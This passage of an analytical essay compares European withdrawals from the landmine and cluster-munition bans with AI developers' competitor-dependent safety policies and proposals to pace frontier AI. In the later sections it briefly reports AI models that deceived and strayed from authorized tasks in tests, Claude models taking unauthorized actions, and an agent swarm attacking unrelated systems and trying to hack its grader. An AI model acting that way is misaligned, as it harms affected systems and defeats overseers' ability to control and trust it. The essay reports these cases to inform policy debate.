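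The best-documented results concern the members. Global Rift reports that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and that the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. According to a joint statement delivered by Norwegian People's Aid (2025), all but two parties had destroyed their stocks. These figures show that members mostly kept their promises, but evidence of stigma has to come from the behaviour of states that made no such promises.

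The United States is the most favourable case. It refused to join because it wanted mines to defend South Korea. Yet until 2024 it transferred no banned mines, made no new ones, and used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002 (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). It also gave more money for mine clearance than any other country.

Some of this restraint had other causes. Congress had stopped American exports of antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty. American troops then spent most of the following decades fighting insurgents who planted explosives on the roads the Americans used. In that kind of war, the army had little reason to lay minefields of its own.

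Other outsiders showed less restraint when they felt threatened. Russia laid mines in Chechnya around 2000. India and Pakistan mined long stretches of their border during the crisis of 2001 and 2002, when the treaty was already in force. Myanmar's army used mines throughout the period. But by the late 2010s researchers could usually confirm only one or two governments a year laying new mines, and Myanmar's was the only one they confirmed every year. Global Rift says the major holdouts "largely avoided" mines, which fits the late 2010s better than the early years.

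The stigma on cluster munitions was weaker than the stigma on landmines. Syria's government used them from 2012, later with Russian help, and a Saudi-led coalition dropped them in Yemen. In July 2023 the United States began sending them to Ukraine, where Russia and Ukraine were already using them. None of these three countries had joined the 2008 treaty.

This record suggests that stigma discouraged outsiders from using mines but did not stop them when they badly wanted the weapon. The effect is hard to measure more exactly because few of the large outsiders fought wars suited to minefields in the 2010s. Russia began such a war with its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

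### Six withdrawals

Lithuania was the first state to leave either treaty, giving notice under the cluster convention in September 2024. Nearby Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined that convention. Yet the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament in March 2025 that Poland was considering leaving it (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*).

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty. They wanted "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending NATO's eastern border, and they promised to keep protecting civilians under the general law of war. Finland's prime minister announced a similar plan in April.

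| State | Treaty | Notice given | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | July 2025 | January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All six were lawful, and none of the five states had used mines while still a member.

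### An exit that closes in wartime

Article 20 of the Ottawa Convention lets a party withdraw on six months' notice if it fully explains its reasons. If the party is in an armed conflict when the six months end, the withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over.

This reverses the general participation clauses of 1868 and 1899, which released states from a ban when a non-party was fighting in the war. The drafters at Ottawa wanted the rule to hold during wars, when armies lay mines. But a government that thinks it may need mines in a future war has to leave while it is at peace, perhaps years before it would lay any. ICDS, a defence think tank in Estonia, argues that Ukraine's position helps explain the timing, because the five states left while they still could. The article probably didn't keep any government in the treaty that wanted to leave, but it did force those governments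 to decide publicly and in advance.

Ukraine ratified the Mine Ban Treaty in 2005 but by late 2024 had still not destroyed some 4.3 million mines left from the Soviet period. Liang notes that Human Rights Watch accused Ukrainian forces of using rockets to scatter mines in 2022. In November 2024 the Biden administration said it would supply Ukraine with more mines. In July 2025 Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation while the war lasted.

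The Convention has no suspension clause, so Ukraine based its suspension on general treaty law. Its foreign ministry said that the circumstances of the war had not existed when Ukraine joined and that nobody could have foreseen them. ICDS reads this as an appeal to the doctrine of fundamental change of circumstances, which can release a state from a treaty when events have radically changed its obligations under that treaty. ICDS thinks the argument is difficult to sustain, since the Convention exists to restrict the use of mines in armed conflict. The drafters had also foreseen that a party might want to leave during a war and included a rule against it.

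Ukraine's moral argument is better than its legal one. Its foreign ministry said that Russia had used mines extensively since 2014 and that their mass use gave "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Ukraine was in effect asking to be released from the ban when fighting a state that had not joined it, as the St Petersburg Declaration automatically released its own parties.

The other members rejected the suspension. Meeting in Geneva in December 2025, without Ukraine, they affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and called on Ukraine to "further engage" with them. Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia also sent formal objections to the UN, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. Ukraine therefore remains a party, and it breaches the treaty when it lays mines. ICDS says that other members could try to sue,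 but that a state unharmed by the mines would first have to establish that each party owes its obligations to all the others.

The members were gentler with the five states that had followed the rules for withdrawing. Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) had urged governments to be "loud and clear" in condemning the withdrawals. The members' final report expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too weak.

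### The case for leaving

Mines help defenders by slowing attackers and steering them toward areas covered by artillery and drones. Mines also wound soldiers, whom others must then carry away. ICDS's main example is the Surovikin Line, more than 800 kilometres of trenches, obstacles and dense minefields that Russia built in occupied Ukraine. The line played a large part in stopping Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive.

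That is good evidence that minefields still matter, but it is less clear how much of the effect came from the antipersonnel mines that the treaty bans. ICDS says its discussion of tactics covers landmines of every kind, and parties to the Ottawa Convention may lay anti-vehicle mines. Supporters of antipersonnel mines can answer that the two kinds work together, since infantry can lift anti-vehicle mines by hand unless something stops them from approaching.

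The Baltic countries are also so small that a Russian advance of a hundred kilometres would take much of their territory. They are building a shared defensive belt up to 50 kilometres deep and would lay antipersonnel mines there only after fighting had begun. ICDS adds that announcing such plans may deter an attack.

People often argue more simply that Russia uses mines freely, so its neighbours should not have to do without them. This combines a complaint about fairness with a claim about usefulness. Mines stop infantry whether or not the other side has mines too, so a minefield would help Finland about as much if Russia had none. Finnish mines would also do little to deter Russia from laying its own, whereas British gas deterred Germany from using gas. Russia's freedom to lay mines matters mostly because it can seize ground quickly and then mine it, which makes the ground hard to win back.

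Russia was also outside the treaty when its neighbours joined. Lithuania ratified in 2003, Estonia and Latvia joined in 2004 and 2005, and Finland and Poland followed in 2012. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a study by Sweden's defence research agency (FOI), examines why Finland gave up mines and then took them back. It lists political shifts in Finland and the United States, and Finland's population and economy, but gives most weight to a new assessment of how Russia fights, drawn from the war in Ukraine. Russia had been outside the treaty throughout, but it now looked more dangerous, and mines seemed more useful against it.

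It is also doubtful that Russian membership would have kept the five in the landmine treaty. Russia had breached the INF Treaty, so its signature might not have reassured them much.

### The case against leaving

Critics of mines have long argued that their military value is small. A 1996 study for the Red Cross, *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which antipersonnel mines played a major part in deciding the outcome. That is a demanding test, because few single weapons decide wars. A small country may reasonably want mines just to delay an attacker until allies arrive. At the Geneva meeting, some delegations argued instead that the human harm mines cause outweighs their military value.

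The evidence of harm to civilians is much stronger. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Landmine Monitor, the campaigners' annual survey, counted 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, about 84 percent of them civilians. About half the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria. Conditions there differ from those on a border where an army records its minefields and warns nearby residents, so Finland should not expect casualties on that scale.

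Ukraine is a closer comparison. Mines or unexploded munitions may contaminate some 132,000 square kilometres of its territory, nearly a quarter of the country. Both armies contributed to this, and part of the contamination comes from shells that failed to explode. A state that mines its own land in self-defence still endangers its own farmers. Self-destruct mechanisms reduce the danger, but ICDS concedes that they sometimes fail.

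The remaining objection is that the exits weaken the rule for everyone. The ICRC warns that any step back risks reversing decades of humanitarian gains. On 2 December 2025, while the members were meeting in Geneva, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rescinded the Biden administration's restrictions on mines. Abramson reports that the new policy removes geographic limits and lets regional commanders decide when to use "non-persistent" mines, which are built to stop working after a time.

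This is roughly what one would expect if stigma restrains outsiders and is weakening. But American policy on mines had already changed several times with the presidency, and Trump had loosened the rules in 2020, when no member was leaving. I see no good way to tell how much the European exits contributed.

The exits have also created a problem inside NATO. Sweden remains a party to the Ottawa Convention and interprets it strictly, which FOI expects to complicate joint operations with Finland. Unlike the cluster munitions treaty, the convention has no explicit rule on working with non-parties.

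### Norway and others who stayed

Six NATO members that share a land border with Russia belonged to the landmine treaty, and only Norway remains in it. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said in April 2025 that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma and make it easier for fighters elsewhere to use mines again. This is also the campaigners' theory, and Norway would bear some of the risk if it were wrong.

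Norway is less exposed than the others, though. Its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north, whereas Finland's runs for more than 1,300. Norway also has a larger stake in the bans, since diplomats finished the text of the Ottawa Convention in Oslo in 1997 and states signed the cluster munitions treaty there in 2008. Its choice shows that a border with Russia does not force a state to leave, but Norway might have left if it had Estonia's geography.

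Lebanon joined the Ottawa Convention in 2026 during a conflict on its own territory, and Norwegian People's Aid praised this as proof that no circumstances justify mines. Lebanon has long suffered from mines and cluster munitions that others left behind, so joining fits its interests as a victim. Finland and Poland decided as states that expect to defend a long front. A government's choice depends not only on the threat it faces but also on whether it sees itself mainly as a user of mines or as a victim of them.

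### Membership, use and production in late 2026

Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) lists 166 parties to the treaty and 31 states outside it. After five withdrawals and Lebanon's accession, 162 states are parties and 35 are not. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Twenty-Third Meeting of the States Parties* gives the dates of the next annual meeting, scheduled for Geneva with Zambia presiding, as 30 November to 4 December 2026.

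Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition, published on 24 November, reports new use of landmines by the armed forces of Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea. Of these five states, only Ukraine is party to the Mine Ban Treaty. The edition also reports new use by armed groups in twelve countries. Researchers found evidence of recently laid mines on the border between Thailand and Cambodia but could not confirm who had laid them.

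Casualties rose by 10 percent in 2025 to their highest level since 2020, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines. ABC News attributes much of it to Myanmar's civil war and to Syrians returning to mined land after the fall of the Assad government. The European withdrawals can't have caused the increase, because the first took effect four days before the year ended.

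The withdrawals have had a clearer effect on production. Finland's army began preparing to buy mines as soon as the country's exit took effect, according to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026). It wants a first million mines, for about 100 million euros, and hopes Finnish companies will start making them in 2028. About half a dozen firms have the capacity, but by October the army had not signed a contract with any. Poland and Lithuania also plan to make mines, and Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) puts the combined Polish and Finnish plans at millions of mines.

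These plans are directly relevant to the economic side of the stigma theory. Mines had become hard to buy partly because so many countries had stopped making them, and European factories could eventually export them unless their governments forbid it. A country that has rebuilt a mine industry will also find it harder to rejoin the ban than one that has only withdrawn.

The cluster munitions treaty has been quieter since Lithuania left. Its members held a review conference in Laos in 2026 (Fruet 2026, in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*) and now have a new five-year action plan. But Yusupov (2026), in the same publication, reports new threats of states buying and spreading cluster munitions in the summer of 2026.

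## AI companies' safety commitments that depend on competitors

An AI company can change its safety policy as soon as its board approves a new text, whereas a state that leaves the landmine treaty has to explain its reasons and wait six months. Still, these policies contain some of the most detailed promises that frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have made about when they will hold back.

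Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organization GovAI. A typical policy lists dangerous abilities that future models might have, such as guiding someone with basic scientific training through making a biological weapon. The company promises to test for those abilities and to have safeguards ready for them. Some safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help, and others stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it.

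### How Anthropic's pledge to pause ended

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment" not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

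The pledge always had an exception, which Williams and Freund show became broader. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, extended the exception to competitors that were merely careless. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act.

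Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. It attributes the change to a collective action problem, since the total risk from AI depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on with weak protections, the least careful would determine how fast AI advanced. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe than if that developer had continued.

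Anthropic added that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the pledge because of a forecast. The naval powers that raised their battleship limit in 1938 could at least cite Japan's refusal to give assurances, whereas Anthropic did not have to cite any rival's conduct. Its forecast may be correct, and a company that expects to break a promise should probably admit it early, but nobody can check a forecast the way inspectors can check what a shipyard is building.

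Williams and Freund report another reason for the change. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very burdensome safeguards or even pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said its newest model had not crossed the next threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. The timing looks convenient, although Anthropic had already published the kind of risk report it expected to have to publish.

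Anthropic still promises unconditionally to keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. But security strong enough to stop a government from stealing the weights is now only a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following such recommendations on its own.

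This was comparable to a state lawfully withdrawing from a weapons ban. Anthropic's board had the power to change the policy, and nobody has shown that the company trained a model in breach of the old one.

### The three competitor clauses

The replacement is a set of competitor clauses, which make a commitment depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still current in mid-November, has three in an appendix.

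One clause applies if Anthropic has a clear lead, meaning that it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant. A rival can therefore end the duty just by catching up, whether or not its own model is safe.

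Another clause applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. One careless competitor in that group is enough to keep the clause from applying. If the clause does apply, Anthropic must match or exceed those competitors' protection, as far as it can judge, and delay its own models until it has done so.

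Under the remaining clause, if Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safety measure is significantly better than its own, and could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match it. It does not promise to delay anything in the meantime. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how good practices can spread without such a clause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies usually then become more interested in the practice.

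Anthropic judges all three triggers itself and concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure. This seriously weakens the two clauses that require delay, because rivals keep their unreleased models and much of their security secret. Anthropic's board and a separate trust that helps govern the company provide a partial check. They must approve the risk report when Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its models add little to the danger others already create. Whenever Anthropic relies even partly on that argument while industry-wide risk is high, it must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors'.

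The two delay clauses do not cover the most likely case, a close race in which at least one rival's safeguards are weak or unknown. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If a few months counts as "soon", Anthropic has no clear lead and would have to delay only if all its close competitors had shown that they were careful.

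### When a model counts as highly capable

Both delay clauses apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

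Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year triple the computing power they use and use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain. At double speed, they would make about an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. The company has revised this threshold twice since February. In July it specified that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI.

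In a filing for a public share offering on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this claim on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. So it is unclear whether any existing model is "highly capable" under the clauses.

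Outsiders can check only part of this. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR calculated from the unredacted report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner, but most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Because the result is so close to 2, the conclusion depends heavily on who measures it.

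### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind reserved

Anthropic's two largest American rivals wrote their own exceptions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to take four steps:

- confirm that the risk has really changed;
- announce the adjustment publicly;
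- check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Google DeepMind was vaguer in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended its safeguards to the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but it set out no procedure for deciding this.

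The three companies would therefore respond differently to a rival's careless release. OpenAI could lower its safeguards after giving public notice, and Google DeepMind could decline to adopt some of its own. Anthropic would keep its unconditional protections however badly the rival behaved, but would have no duty to delay a stronger model. OpenAI's procedure is the most open of the three, but the minimum it sets is to stay somewhat safer than the careless rival, which is not very demanding.

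### How these clauses compare with those in the treaties

Anthropic's two delay clauses partly resemble the general participation clauses of 1868 and 1899 and the naval escalator clauses of 1930 and 1936.

| | General participation clause | Naval escalator clause | Anthropic's delay clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Members are bound | Members are bound | Anthropic has no duty to delay |
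| Trigger | A non-party joins the war | A member feels threatened by an outsider's ships | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all close rivals are careful |
| Who judges | Nobody needs to, since the war is public | The member that wants release | Anthropic |
| Effect | The ban lapses | The limit rises | A duty to delay begins |
| Notice | None | Reasons given to the other members | None required by the clauses |

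In all three cases, people who would accept a restraint if everyone did will not accept it while an outsider is free of it. The clause about careful competitors is closest to the general participation clause, because one outsider is enough to end the restraint. It is narrower in that Anthropic counts only competitors that have a highly capable model or soon will, whereas even a minor ally outside the treaty could end the ban.

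The main difference is whether the commitment still binds when nobody knows what outsiders are doing. A member of the 1936 naval treaty stayed bound until it claimed that an outsider had exceeded the limit. Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has strong evidence about its rivals, so it is free to proceed when it is uncertain. Williams and Freund describe the same reversal within the company's policy. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if others lagged. It now starts from weaker ones and will add more if others do, or if it is well ahead. The 2024 exception was thus a kind of escalator clause, as is OpenAI's.

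The treaties also had other parties, who could object, retaliate or propose a new limit, as Britain and France did in 1938. Anthropic's policy is one company's promise, with no partner to consult. The company must publish changes by the day they take effect, while a party to the 1899 gas declaration had to give a year's notice to leave. However, neither kind of treaty clause resembled the promise to match a rival's better safeguard, which can only raise standards.

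### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Critics say Anthropic made an unconditional promise and later added conditions. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one reader recalled that almost every Anthropic employee they had asked called the policy an explicit commitment. The employees contrasted it with vaguer assurances about not pushing AI capabilities forward, and told the reader to hold the company to it.

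Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, disagrees. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, which had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself.

Karnofsky is right about the text, at least from 2024, when the exception became broad enough to cover ordinary competitors. But Anthropic put the exception in a footnote and the "public commitment" at the top of its summary, so the critics have good reason to feel misled, even if a lawyer would find no breach.

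Defenders of these conditional commitments argue that a company that paused alone would hand the lead to whoever is least careful. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Quartz reports that Anthropic later argued that one company's pause would change who leads without bringing about the wider deliberation needed.

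This argument depends on how competitors would respond. If they carried on as before, a pause would achieve little except putting Anthropic behind them. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but they think a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted others to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while the company keeps deploying would not have the same effect. The argument also depends on whether the rivals who took the lead would be less careful, which a company is badly placed to judge about its own competitors.

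Williams and Freund were fairly negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they thought less was lost by dropping the pledge to pause than it seemed. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, or kept it and used the exception, but using the exception would have tempted the company to understate the danger it was adding. Williams and Freund prefer what Anthropic did, which was to drop the pledge openly and publish more about its risks. They still worry that companies that copied the original policy will now drop the pledge too, without the extra openness.

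### Restraint that the clauses did not require

Companies have since held models back without waiting for rivals to do the same. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced new safety practices in August 2026 after finding that its coming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. A month later, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. It was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

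This is good evidence that a frontier developer will sometimes give up a release in a close race. It is weaker evidence that a developer will act against its commercial interests, because customers do not want a deceptive model either, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic paused some training after Claude models took unauthorized actions in tests, but Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) stresses that neither Anthropic nor the other company it covers was stopping. In October, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interpreted Anthropic's share filing to mean that it would not slow down on its own, beyond letting in outside evaluators. On 30 November, Amodei announced in an essay on pacing AI that Anthropic had slowed down on its own to some extent. It had delayed pretraining, the long first stage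 of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable successors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this delay hopelessly small and compares it to a driver near a cliff in thick fog slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

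Amodei himself describes six weeks as a substantial loss in such a race, so the delay is evidence against the idea that no company can slow down alone. It does not show that Anthropic would accept falling a year behind, which is closer to what the old pledge might have required.

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the new one was still much more capable of hacking.

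Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Moonshot cannot monitor or withdraw those copies, so what it leaves out of training matters more than it would for a model that runs only on the company's own computers. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that even with the restriction, the model led its open-weight rivals on one independent index in early December. Anthropic's promise to match a rival's better safeguard would probably not apply to this restriction, because the promise covers only the risks that Anthropic's policy prioritizes, and the policy lists no threshold for cyberattacks.

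## Proposals to slow AI among a few companies and states

A developer that delays a model alone may fall behind, which was Anthropic's main reason for making its promises depend on what its rivals did. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would reduce that risk by slowing a group of developers together. They differ most in whom they would bind. One would limit only frontier developers in democratic countries, while another would hold every state to the same limits, including those that had not joined.

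### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and the world had no way to slow down together.

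The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The tools would presumably include ways to check what a developer is training and how much computing power it is using.

The statement does not distinguish between insiders and outsiders. It concerns the pace of all frontier AI development, so an agreement based on it would eventually have to include Chinese developers, but it contains no plan for persuading them. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Rivals rarely agree so publicly, though the statement did not commit their companies to anything. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that he would like companies to start designing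 ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

### Amodei's three steps

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further and called for AI companies to slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that was grading it. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

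He saw little point in the 2023 calls for a pause, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of that time. He thinks current models are well worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

| Step | Who would be bound | Who would remain free |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic now, and other frontier developers if they agree or governments require it | Developers that refuse, where no law requires it |
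| Democratic coordination | Frontier developers in democratic countries | Developers in China and other authoritarian states |
| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments that reach an agreement | States that stay out |

Embedded evaluators are outside experts, from groups such as METR, who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. They would let others check whether a company kept a later promise to slow down, though their presence alone would not slow anyone. With evaluators in place, AI companies would not be as uncertain about their rivals as the naval powers were about Japan's battleships in 1938, unless a rival refused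 to let evaluators in.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". This partial-scope agreement would leave out the most dangerous competitor, much like the naval treaties. The third step would bring in authoritarian governments as far as possible. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order and that some may be much harder than others.

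### From an essay to a bill

In his November sequel, Amodei outlined a law for frontier developers based on five principles:

- companies must assess the risks of their models;
- outsiders must test and audit them;
- evaluators must work inside the companies;
- speed limits must prevent AI from improving itself without human control;
- the frontier as a whole must advance at a safe pace.

He suggests letting the government block risky training, and making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

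Anthropic says it has taken first steps toward following these principles voluntarily. Embedded evaluators have begun work there, and the company has adopted the six-week training delay and the 14-day wait described earlier. The law Amodei wants would make every frontier developer wait four to six times as long between models as Anthropic does now. This fits his view that a company can exercise more restraint if its rivals must do the same.

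A U.S. law would also bind every frontier developer within the country's jurisdiction, including any that thinks the danger is exaggerated, whereas a pact binds only the companies that agree to it. Foreign developers would still be outside unless their own governments passed similar laws or the U.S. law set conditions for selling in the American market.

### What rival leaders accepted

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed the September call, according to Axios. Public support for a slowdown, however, does not oblige a company to delay anything.

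The nearest thing to a joint commitment was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

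1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
2. an internal team that checks those controls;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest.

None of these layers limits how fast a company may advance. The outside auditor resembles Amodei's embedded evaluator, but might visit only occasionally and lack an employee's access. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although its text says lawmakers may eventually want to codify the measures. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

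The leaders who endorsed pacing in September therefore accepted no speed limit under the accord. The November plan did worse, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes its reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

### Whether the plan protects the leaders

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means that companies shape regulation to suit themselves, often by supporting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic is one of the richest AI companies and Amodei wants Congress to adopt rules he outlined.

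The charge of self-interest applies better to some of the rules than to others. Audits and embedded evaluators cost a large company relatively little and could burden a new one, though a law limited to frontier developers would spare most small firms. A compulsory wait before using a stronger model to build its successor would give slower rivals time to catch up, so it would be odd for a market leader to want one. Anthropic has also asked for regulation since at least 2023, long before its recent commercial success. None of this proves that Amodei's motives are pure, but Congress can judge each rule without knowing his motives.

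Competition law is a more technical obstacle. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output. If several AI companies privately agreed to release models more slowly, customers or prosecutors could accuse them of holding back products to keep prices high. A safety motive might not be a valid defense, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

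Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Legislation would largely solve the problem, because companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with each other. Congress could also exempt certain safety agreements from competition law. Until it does either, sharing methods is legally safer for companies than setting a common pace. The White House accord provides for regular meetings on standards and best practices, but a president's signature does not exempt anyone from competition law.

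### Losing the lead to outsiders

The most common objection in Washington is that a slowdown would help China. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has argued that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

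Amodei replies that a coordinated slowdown need not give up the companies' commercial position or the American lead. The commercial claim is convincing if every close rival takes part. The claim about the American lead depends on how far behind Chinese developers are and whether export controls keep them there. If Chinese developers are six months behind and the gap would otherwise stay constant, American companies can slow down by at most six months before losing their lead. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so his plan needs a lead of about that length, controls that widen the gap, or an agreement with China.

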